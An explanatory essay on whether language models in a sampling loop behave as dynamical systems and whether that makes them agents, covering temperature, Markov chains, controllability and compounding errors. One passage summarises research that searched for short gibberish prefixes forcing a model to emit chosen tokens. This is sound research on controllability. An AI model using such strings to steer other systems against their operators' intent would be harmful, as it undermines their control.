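# Do autoregressive language models behave like dynamical systems, and does this make them agents?

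## What do prediction, dynamical system and agent mean here?

A language model is a computer program, now nearly always a large neural network, that estimates what comes next in a text. Each run of the model produces only one estimate. To generate a page of prose or a conversation, another program has to pick a continuation from the estimate, add it to the text and run the model again on the longer text, hundreds or thousands of times. This loop looks a lot like what mathematicians call a dynamical system, which is something that moves from state to state under a fixed rule. The loop also produces text containing plans, bargaining and attempts to get things done, much like the work of an agent. How well either comparison holds depends on how the terms are defined, and "agent" is hard to define.

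### Prediction and sampling

Text goes into the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually one token each, while rare ones are split into several. The context is all the tokens available to the model when it makes a prediction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose context can hold about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

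The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example context "So long and thanks for", for which an illustrative model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model would also spread a little probability over many thousands of other tokens. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which the model computes before any token is chosen.

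Training needs no teacher, because any written text already contains the answers. If each word counts as one token, the sentence "Rain fell all night" yields three training examples:

- context "Rain", next token "fell"
- context "Rain fell", next token "all"
- context "Rain fell all", next token "night"

The score on each example is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three, and the cost grows without limit as the probability nears zero. For a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the costs add up:

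$$L = -\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If the model gave "fell" a probability of 1/8, "all" 1/4 and "night" 1/2, the loss is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. The model's probability for the whole continuation is the product of the three, 1/64, which also gives a loss of 6 bits. So when a model's total loss on single tokens falls, its loss on the whole text falls by the same amount. Training nudges the network's numerical parameters to lower the loss, over trillions of tokens.

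A model's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose "fell" follows "Rain" 70% of the time and "stopped" follows it the other 30%. A model that gives "fell" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits. Even the best possible predictor has a loss above zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and the person got 89 of 129 right. From such experiments, he estimated that a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters still has about one bit of uncertainty per letter, compared with nearly five bits for blind guessing.

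A predictor can generate text by autoregressive sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a token from its distribution and appending it to the context. In the textbook's example, the draw gives "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model now assigns a high probability to "the". A rollout is the text that one such run produces from a given starting context. Another run from the same context might draw "the" first and produce a very different text.

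How random the draws are depends on a setting, the temperature $\tau$. The sampling program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the four words above this gives:

| Next token | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

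At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Near zero, it picks the most likely token every time. Very low temperatures produce peaked distributions and repetitive text, while very high ones produce flat distributions and incoherent text, according to the lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024). Their sample at a temperature of 3 starts with a professor on her phone and within two sentences mentions half a planet and an hour in Moscow. So any claim about how a model behaves over a long rollout is partly a claim about the temperature.

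### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because in some text, such as exam papers, one question follows another. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further with demonstrations of good answers, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, or rewards for outcomes that a program can check, such as the correct result of a sum. The chatbots most people have used are post-trained.

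Ettinger and colleagues trained one base model into three quite different kinds of model. The "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the "Instruct" models give short replies and can call outside software. The "RL-Zero" models were trained directly from the base model by rewarding outcomes, without demonstrations first. All three kinds still output a next-token distribution and run in the same loop, but the training changed the distribution.

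The border between base training and post-training is a bit less clean than the names suggest. In a late stage of base training, the same team deliberately mixed in instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The objective was still prediction, but some of the text being predicted already looked like an assistant at work. So if a base model behaves like an assistant, one has to look at its training data before drawing conclusions about prediction as such. Open releases help. *Represented but misread* (2026), for instance, compares base models with the checkpoints saved after each later stage, which is about the only way to find out which stage introduced a behaviour.

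### Dynamical systems

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and an update rule that takes each state to the next. The sequence of states from a given start is called a trajectory. For example, the state of a pendulum is its position and velocity. Given both, the laws of motion determine both a moment later, and repeating this step gives the whole swing. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum photographed hanging straight down could be at rest or in the middle of a swing. The main difficulty in describing something as a dynamical system is choosing the state, which must include all the information about the past that the update rule needs.

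The rule may also be random, assigning to each state a set of probabilities for the next one. If those probabilities depend only on the present state, the process is a Markov chain. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives an example with three letters. A is followed by B with probability 4/5 or C with probability 1/5. B is followed by A or B with equal probability. C is followed by A (1/2), B (2/5) or C (1/10). The starting state now determines only the probability of each trajectory. Starting from A, for example, the chance that the next three letters are B, B, A is 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/5. Over a long run, B makes up 16/27 of the letters, whatever the starting letter.

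A system whose next step depends only on its present state can still have a long memory, because the state can include what came before. If each letter of a text depends on the previous two, for example, the states can be pairs of letters, and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives 729 of them. Shannon described the state as the "residue of influence" from what came before. For a language model, the obvious choice of state is the context, which makes the number of states extremely large.

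Shannon also ran such a process on English by hand, which was the start of generating text from a predictor. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. Then he opened it at another page, read on until he met that letter, and wrote down the one that followed it. He looked for the new letter on another page, and so on, using the book in place of a table of probabilities. A version that took account of the two preceding letters gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS". When he moved from letters to whole words, each chosen according to the one before, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noticed that the samples stayed coherent over about twice the span of text used to choose each letter or word. He stopped there because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of work. Modern models have a much better predictor and a much longer context, but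 they generate text by recognisably the same procedure.

### Agents

In ordinary speech, an agent is something that acts for ends. A woman walking to the station and a log drifting towards a weir both get steadily closer to a place, but only the woman's route depends on where it leads. She would take another street if hers were closed, while a dam would stop the log. This distinction is harder to apply to a thermostat, which also compensates for obstacles, for example by keeping the heating on longer when a window is open. Existing precise definitions of an agent disagree about such cases and about what to look at when deciding them.

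Some uses of the word "agent" don't imply that a system has goals. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, introduce the large language model as "a computational agent that can interact conversationally with people", where "agent" means little more than a program people can interact with.

Doubts about whether a language model is an agent in the stronger sense go back at least to the summer of 2020, just after OpenAI released the base model GPT-3. That July, the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short responses by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. In it, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", because it has no apparent goals or preferences beyond completing text. He thought it was more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or perhaps an engine that can drive many agents, in which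 case perhaps we should assess those systems for agency. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave an example in the same collection. GPT-3 continues a text in the voice of whoever opens it, so it praises science after an opening by Sarah, who likes science, and criticizes it after an opening by Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

Chalmers offered this as a first impression in a short piece, and his two images differ on where the agent is. A chameleon takes on the look of something else, which puts the agent in the text, where Sarah and Bob are. The engine image suggests that the agent is the larger system that contains the model, since an engine is only one part of a machine.

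In September 2022 the pseudonymous author janus developed the first of these ideas into a theory in the essay "Simulators". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI risk had imagined three kinds of advanced AI: an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT is a simulator rather than any of these. In this view, GPT is a rule by which text evolves, much as physical things evolve under the laws of physics, and agency belongs to some of the characters the rule produces, not to the rule itself. The theory thus connects the idea of a dynamical system to the question of agency. The essay came out shortly before ChatGPT, and both janus and Chalmers were thinking mainly of base models. Whether their picture also fits models that developers have since trained on rewards and connected to other software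 is a separate question.

### Three candidates for agency

"Is GPT an agent?" is at least three questions. Suppose a context opens a story in which two people haggle over a used car.

The first candidate is the network, meaning the trained parameters and the fixed computation that turns any context into a next-token distribution. It produces both the seller's lines and the buyer's, so it can hardly share the aims of both. If the network has an aim of its own, that aim should show in every kind of text it produces, whoever is speaking. People usually suggest that this aim is accurate prediction.

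The character is the seller, who bluffs, holds out for his price and changes tactics when the buyer heads for the door. He exists only in the text and lasts only while the text continues to portray him. The helpful assistant in a chatbot can be seen as a character too. Jurafsky and Martin show that a question typed into a chatbot reaches the model as part of a longer text that opens with a description of the assistant, and that the model continues this text. But post-training has made the assistant a far more likely character than Sarah or Bob, and people disagree about whether it is still only a character.

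The third candidate is the system formed by the model, its tools and its environment. For example, someone might give the model an email account and ask it to buy a car. A surrounding program detects text in a certain format, treats it as a command, sends the message to a real dealer and adds the dealer's reply to the context. Software companies sell such systems as "AI agents", but the name is not evidence that they are or aren't agents. The haggling now affects whether the user gets a car, which is a result outside the text. If one dealer refuses, the system can keep working towards that result by trying another, which is the sort of behaviour that distinguished the woman from the log. It is hard to say where this system ends, since the dealer, the saved files and the person who set the task all affect what happens next.

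## Does repeated sampling make a predictive model a dynamical system?

A network fits the definition of a dynamical system only when combined with a sampler, because the network outputs a list of probabilities, which it can't take in as its next context. The sampler uses those probabilities to pick a token and appends it to the context, and the network runs again. The pair's long-run behaviour depends heavily on the sampler's settings and on what one chooses to call the state.

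### The construction

Let the state $s_t$ be the whole context after $t$ steps. One step of autoregressive sampling draws a token $y_{t+1}$ from the distribution $p(y \mid s_t)$ and appends it, so the next state is $s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_{t+1})$.

Jan K named the parts of this step in a January 2023 LessWrong post on "semiotic physics", which grew out of a seminar on janus's simulator theory. The transition rule is the function from a text to next-token probabilities, the sampling procedure is the draw, and the evolution operator combines both with the appending. All the randomness comes from the draw. The process is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

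The post instead called the single token the state and the text so far the trajectory, and several readers objected in the comments. The last token alone doesn't determine what comes next, just as a pendulum's position alone doesn't determine its motion. Jan K replied that in some physical systems the state is still the position, and the dynamics also depend on the direction from which the system arrived. But physicists include velocity in the state because of that dependence, so the readers seem to have the stronger argument.

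An experiment in the same post also supports them. Jan K had ada, a language model from OpenAI, generate series of coin flips, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The sampler set the probability of every other token to zero. The series ended in tails much more often than in heads, and the probability of each flip changed with the flips before it. After four or five identical tokens in a row, the model gave the same token a high probability again. The most likely series was all tails, and its probability fell far more slowly than with a fair coin, where each further flip halves it. If the last flip were the whole state, the next-token probabilities would be the same after the first 0 in a row as after the tenth. This was one model with an unusual sampler, so the bias towards tails may not generalise, but one case is enough to rule out the last token as the whole state.

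The post's theorems were less sound. According to the first proposition, the probability of a "token bridge", a text that leads from one given token to another, always falls as the bridge gets longer, and tends to zero. A reader pointed out that "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10" is a shorter bridge from 1 to 10 than the full count, yet a reasonable model would give it a lower probability. The probability also need not tend to zero, because a product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can stay above zero if they approach 1 fast enough. For example, suppose that after $n$ copies of a token a model gives another copy a probability of $1 - 1/(n+1)^2$. Starting from one copy, the chance that it repeats the token forever is exactly 1/2.

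On 21 February Jan K acknowledged that the first two propositions had been wrong and revised them. The revised first proposition is true but fairly modest. It requires a fixed gap between 1 and the probability of almost every token, and it covers only what happens as one keeps appending tokens to a given text. The revised second proposition is that, over many steps, the single most likely path governs the total chance of getting from one token to another. This still seems to need a further condition. For example, each possible series of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, but the 20th flip lands heads half the time because more than 500,000 series end that way.

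To save work, real systems cache the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them at the next step. In the standard case these cached activations add no independent state, because the text determines them. Deleting the cache and running the network on the text again gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as "a stateless feed-forward map" whose only memory in the loop is its window of text. Some programs, however, drop the oldest tokens but keep activations that the network computed while those tokens were still in the window. The dropped text can then affect the next token through activations that the remaining text no longer determines, so the state has to include those activations.

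### Growing texts and fixed windows

If the state is the whole text, no state ever recurs, because every step makes the text longer. A text that repeats a sentence fifty times is a different state from one that repeats it forty-nine times. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that claims about loops and attractors in such a system are really claims about its recent tokens. The usual theorems about long-run distributions don't directly apply. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of work that applies control theory to these models, lists the growing state as one difference between them and the systems that engineers describe with differential equations.

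But every model of this kind has a maximum context length, and one way to generate text beyond it is to drop the oldest token whenever a new one is added. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, there are $V + V^2 + \dots + V^K$ possible states, a finite but very large number. For GPT-3, they estimate about $10^{9632}$ possible one-step transitions, while the model was trained on about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. Contexts shorter than $K$ occur only at the start, because once the window is full it stays full.

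A process like this cannot get permanently stuck in a subset of its full windows if the sampler draws from the full distribution at a temperature above zero, because the network's last operation, the softmax, gives every token some probability. For example, if a three-token window reads AAA, the sampler could draw B, then A, then B, which would replace all three tokens and leave BAB. In the same way, the process can move from any full window to any other in exactly $K$ steps. So no set of full windows, short of all of them, can be an absorbing set, which is a set of states that a random process cannot leave once it has entered. Zekri and colleagues show that the chain therefore has a single long-run distribution, called the stationary distribution, and approaches it from every prompt.

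The proof says very little about any text that someone might really generate. Write $\varepsilon$ for the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. After $n$ steps, the chance of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}.$$

There are $V^K$ possible destinations and their probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/V^K$. For a model the size of GPT-3 this is around $10^{-9628}$, and the bound stays close to 1 until the text is more than $10^{9600}$ tokens long. Actual convergence could be much faster, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that. Zekri and colleagues suggest treating the stationary distribution as a proxy for the model's understanding of language. That seems generous, since a rollout of realistic length need not come close to it.

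Convergence to a stationary distribution could be observed directly only in a tiny model with two tokens and a context window of three, which gives 14 states. The model converged in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 steps at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

Their mathematics also helps with growing texts. In the transformers they consider, the scores that enter the softmax are bounded, so every token has a probability of at least $1/(V e^{2B/\tau})$ in any context, where $B$ limits the size of the output weights and $\tau$ is the temperature. Such a model can't drift towards certainty as the $1 - 1/(n+1)^2$ example requires, because at every step it has at least a small fixed chance of leaving a repetition, however long the text is.

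### A system with two tokens

The smallest interesting case has a vocabulary of A and B and a window of one token. Suppose that A follows A with probability 0.9 and B follows B with probability 0.6. Over a long text, the process must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. If $a$ is the share of A, this means

$$0.1\,a = 0.4\,(1 - a),$$

which gives $a = 0.8$. The first token hardly matters after a while. Ten steps on, the chance of an A is 80.0% for a text that began with A and 79.9% for one that began with B.

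Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. After A, the squares are 0.81 for A and 0.01 for B, which rescale to 0.988 and 0.012. After B, they are 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, which rescale to 0.308 and 0.692. In the long run, the model now produces A about 96% of the time.

| Temperature | A after A | B after B | Average unbroken run of A | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
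| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 10 tokens | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.692 | 82 tokens | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.99998 | 0.884 | about 59,000 tokens | over 99.9% |

As the temperature approaches zero, A follows A and B follows B with near certainty. At zero, both tokens are fixed points, meaning that the rule maps each to itself, so a text that starts with B contains only B. At any temperature above zero, however low, a text that starts with B eventually switches to A, and in the long run nearly all its tokens are A. At a temperature of 0.05, the first switch takes about 3,300 tokens on average, so someone who watched for 500 tokens would probably see only B and could easily conclude that the text would never switch. The same difficulty affects measurements of loops in real models, which have vastly more states and are observed for much less time relative to that number.

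### Samplers that create traps

Greedy decoding, the zero-temperature case, always takes the most likely token, so every state has exactly one successor. With a fixed window there are only finitely many states, so the process must eventually return to a window it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle forever. (The fixed points A and B are cycles of length one.) This argument fails when the text keeps growing, because no state recurs, and a greedy model could in principle count upwards without end.

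Many samplers work at an ordinary temperature but discard unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Farid notes that such rules leave generation a Markov chain, but they can remove the guarantee that a text will escape a loop, so whether it can escape depends partly on the sampling rule. Suppose we apply nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 to the two tokens above, at a temperature of 1. After B, the sampler keeps both tokens, since B alone reaches only 0.6. After A, it keeps only A, which reaches 0.9 alone. A text can therefore move from B to A but never back, and A has become an absorbing set even though the network still gives B a probability of 0.1.

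Most models have a special stop token that marks the end of a text, and the program halts when the sampler draws it. We can represent this by adding a "finished" state that the system never leaves. If the stop token's probability never falls below some fixed positive value, every rollout eventually ends, so the long-run distribution is trivial, with all its probability on "finished". If that probability is one in a thousand at each step, half of all rollouts end within about 700 tokens. The interesting questions concern what happens before a rollout ends. The stationary distribution that Zekri and colleagues derive describes a program that keeps running after it draws a stop token.

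### Steering a trajectory

In May 2023, after users had got a popular chatbot to write things that readers found spooky or outrageous, Soatto and colleagues asked who can steer a model's text, and where to. They treat a sentence as a trajectory that starts from a first token and ends when the model produces an end-of-sentence token. At each step, every token in the window moves back one place and the new token takes the free place at the end. A conversation is the same system with an outside input, because the user supplies some of the tokens.

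The reachable set of a starting point is the set of sentences the loop can produce from it. At a high enough temperature, this includes every string of tokens, so reachability is rather uninformative. Soatto and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting point leads to it within a limited number of steps with probability close to 1. A sentence is meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces of text on the Internet. A meaning is a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent.

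Soatto and colleagues then prove two theorems about a user who wants to control the last few tokens of the window. This is possible only if, whatever the most recent tokens are, changing the earlier ones can produce every possible next token. A sufficient condition, though a very demanding one, is that the token at one particular position in the context determines the next token uniquely, so that trying every token in that position produces every token in the vocabulary as output. Their further claim that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings rests on a postulate about how such a chatbot behaves, which the theorems don't establish. They present the work as a provisional first attempt.

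Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes these results hard to use, because real inputs include gibberish. They allow any string of tokens and set the temperature to zero, so that each prompt has one result. They searched by computer for short strings that, placed in front of a Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue with a chosen token. With at most ten added tokens, they produced the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely candidates at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

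This result concerns control over only one token. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested whether a user can bring properties of whole replies, such as length or formality, to any desired value from any starting prompt. They found that controllability was "surprisingly fragile" and varied with the model and the task. The two findings are compatible, because forcing a single token by searching over strange strings is much easier than holding a whole reply to a standard with ordinary prompting. Controllability has little to do with agency in either case, since it measures what someone outside the system can make it do, and things that aren't agents, such as bicycles, are also controllable.

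### Is the label trivial?

One could object that almost any program with a loop is a dynamical system. A program that prints the whole numbers in order has a state, which is the current number, and a rule for updating it, which is to add one. The Markov property seems just as easy to satisfy. It holds here because the state contains the entire text, and any random sequence, such as the daily weather, becomes a Markov chain if the state includes its whole history.

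We can define the probability of a novelist's next word given everything on the page, but she also carries unwritten moods and plans from one sentence to the next. Two novelists who wrote the same first chapter could have very different second chapters in mind. A language model in the standard setup carries over nothing beyond the text, so two runs that reach the same context have the same probabilities for everything that follows, even if a person typed the text in one run and the model generated it in the other. Anything that works like a plan must either be in the text or be recomputed by the network at each step. This is a substantive fact about how these systems work, and treating the context as the state makes it easy to see.

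Although the text is a complete state for the sampling loop, it is an incomplete description of the world in a story. A commenter on Jan K's post gives the example of a tale about a princess whose dress the text never describes. The state doesn't determine the dress's colour, so two rollouts from the same point can give different answers. The post makes a similar point about characters' intentions, which sampling may determine only as the text continues.

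The complaint about the Markov property is stronger as a complaint about usefulness. Two numbers are enough to predict a pendulum, whereas a language model's state can be tens of thousands of tokens long and almost never occurs twice. A dynamical description would explain much more if a short summary of the text, such as its topic and tone, were enough to predict roughly where it goes next. Jan K proposes a similar approach, which uses software that places similar sentences near each other to map each text to a point in a space of meanings, and then studies how the point moves. This isn't guaranteed to work. Two texts can share a topic and tone but continue differently because of a detail the summary leaves out, in which case the summary isn't a state. We would have to measure whether any summary comes close to being one.

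Another commenter on the post raised what may be the best objection, that repeating a language model's predictions may not add much complexity. In physics, people usually know a simple rule and want to understand the complicated patterns it produces over many steps. Here the rule is itself a huge neural network. If most of the computation happens within a single prediction, the network is the main thing to study, and the shape of its trajectories is a side issue. The commenter allowed that this could change if models came to rely more on writing out their reasoning, and to a good extent they have. A model that works through a long proof before it answers uses its earlier tokens as working memory, so some of the computation happens across many predictions. The objection is weaker for such models than for the base models of early 2023, though the network still does a great deal of computation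 at every step.

Proving that a language model is a dynamical system would not show whether it is an agent, because dynamical systems include both agents, such as the woman walking to the station, and things that are not agents, such as the log drifting towards the weir.

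## What changes when a model reads its own output?

During base training, the context for every prediction is text that somebody wrote. Given "Rain fell all night", a model predicts "night" from "Rain fell all", even if it gave "fell" almost no probability two steps earlier. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the correct text replaces the learner's guess at every step. In a rollout, whatever the sampler draws joins the context instead. If it draws "frogs" after "Rain", the model has to continue from "Rain frogs".

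### A perfect predictor

The switch from real text to sampled text does no harm by itself. As with the loss on a whole text, the token probabilities multiply, by the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A perfect predictor's rollouts have exactly the distribution of the training text, provided the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose again that "fell" follows "Rain" 70% of the time and "stopped" the other 30%, and that "all" follows "Rain fell" half the time. Then 35% of real texts that start with "Rain" continue with "fell all". A model with exactly these probabilities draws "fell" 70% of the time and then "all" in half of those cases, so it also produces "fell all" 35% of the time. The same multiplication works for texts of any length. At a temperature of 0.5, which changes the probabilities, the same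 model would draw "fell" about 84% of the time.

Real models are imperfect, and on real text their excess loss adds up across tokens. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits per token above the lowest possible, the excess over 500 tokens is 5 bits, so the model typically gives a real text about 1/32 of the probability it should. But loss on real text is a poor measure of the model's predictions in contexts that people hardly ever write, such as "Rain frogs". Training barely constrains those predictions, and one unlucky draw can take a rollout into such a context, where the next draw may be odd as well.

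*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) tested whether earlier errors in generated text cause later ones. It divided the total error in the text by the average error per step. This ratio would grow in proportion to the length of the text if errors only added up, and faster if earlier errors caused later ones. The paper reports that the ratio grows faster, and that perplexity, a standard score based on the log loss on real text, does not reflect this.

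### The compounding argument

The worry is older than large language models. It comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying records of an expert, such as a driver. Pretraining fits this description if we treat writers as the experts and each token as an action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a copier's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that, in situations the expert gets into, the copier departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$, and that each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the copier's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

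$$T^2 \varepsilon.$$

Roughly, the copier has a chance of up to $T\varepsilon$ of leaving the expert's path at some point. After that, it may do badly at up to $T$ steps, because the records don't show how to get back.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Suppose a model keeps a record of whether a lamp is on. It works out each entry from the previous entry and a list of switch presses, with a 1% chance of a slip each time. If someone corrected each entry before the model wrote the next one, a record of 500 entries would contain 5 wrong ones on average. If the model relies on its own uncorrected entries, about 225 are wrong on average, because a slip makes every later entry wrong until another slip cancels it. These numbers follow from a formula by Kääriäinen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell,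 2010) uses the formula to show that quadratic growth can occur. For short records, doubling the length nearly quadruples the average number of errors, from 0.5 in 10 entries to 1.9 in 20.

Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the copier act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the copier reaches, and add the answers to the training data. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the gap between the copier's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to $T$. They tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

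Training on log loss, as language models do, can also reduce the growth of error with task length from quadratic to linear. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for cases where the same network acts at every step, the expert's choices involve no chance, and the network can represent the expert exactly. If the expert's choices involve chance, as a writer's words do for a model predicting them, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copier did no worse relative to the expert as tasks got longer. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

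Probably no network represents human writers exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the representation is inexact, next-token prediction can amplify the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The paper suggests that no efficient training method is likely to do much better in the worst case. The amplification may be much smaller for ordinary text.

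### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known version of the argument for language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, trace it to his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of being an error, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens contains no error is

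$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, about 0.7% of texts would be free of errors. The result is very sensitive to $e$, and lowering it to 0.001 would raise the share to 61%.

The algebra is correct, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.

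It is also unclear what counts as an error. A token that differs from the one a person wrote need not be wrong. For example, two people who each continue "Rain" with the probabilities above will choose different words 42% of the time. So $e$ has to be the rate of tokens that spoil the text for some purpose, and we can't calculate it from the training loss.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context and carry much risk of error. They cite a measurement that puts the share of such tokens at about 9%, or 45 in a text of 500. If each key token goes wrong 1% of the time and the others never do, the chance of an error-free text is 64%, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens carried that risk. But if the share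 stays at 9% as texts get longer, the decay is still exponential, only slower. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction that the share is stable. They acknowledge that they fitted no curves to data.

### Allowing for recovery

The assumption that matters most is probably that no error can be repaired. Consider a Markov chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability 0.01. LeCun's formula describes the case in which it never returns, so that "off track" is an absorbing set. Now suppose that a text that is off track returns with probability 0.2 at each step. As with the tokens A and B, departures must balance returns in the long run. If $q$ is the share of time off track,

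$$0.01\,(1 - q) = 0.2\,q,$$

so $q = 0.01/0.21$, or about 5%. A spell off track lasts five steps on average, and a spell on track lasts a hundred. Even quite low recovery rates change the result a great deal:

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
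| 0.2 | 95.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The table gives the chance that the text is on track at a given step. Recovery does not change the chance that the text contains no errors at all, which is 0.7% after 500 steps in every row. For a proof, being on track at the end usually matters more, because a reader can ignore a false start that the writer has since corrected. Avoiding every error matters more if one of the steps sends an irreversible bank transfer.

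"On track" also leaves out most details of a text, and some of those details surely affect its chance of recovery. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models written-out reasoning as a Markov chain of correct and error states, and treats whether such a model is adequate as an empirical question.

### What models do after a mistake

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are independent, using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words with a number for each, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of these, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, got every turn right through turn 15 in fewer than half its attempts.

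To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record had no errors, but they also got worse as the share rose. LeCun's argument assumes that errors are independent, but in these models one error makes the next more likely, which strengthens his conclusion.

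Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, behaved differently. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text the way it began, or that the models may rely less on the record, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without thinking, which gives the second explanation some support.

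Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The test therefore shows that the thinking models avoided new errors, but it doesn't show that they repaired old ones.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to measuring repair by inserting distracting reasoning into a model's own and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. On problems with a solve rate of eight out of eight, OpenThinker-1.5B recovered 93% of the time, QwQ-32B 69% and LIMO-32B only 15%. OpenThinker-1.5B is about a twentieth the size of the other two, so larger models don't necessarily recover more often. If LIMO-32B had a fixed 20% chance of recovery at every step, it would nearly always recover within a few dozen steps, so for this model the inserted text acts much more like a trap. A model's own mistakes may be easier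 or harder to escape than the inserted text used in this test.

Methods for scoring reasoning have started to allow for repair. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a solution and estimates, for each step, the probability that it breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. This is the two-state chain with rates that vary from step to step. When they used the model's scores to guide a search for solutions, the results were on average 5.6% better than with an established scoring model. This is only indirect evidence for repair, because the two scoring models were also trained on different data, but it does show that a scoring model that allows for repair works well in practice.

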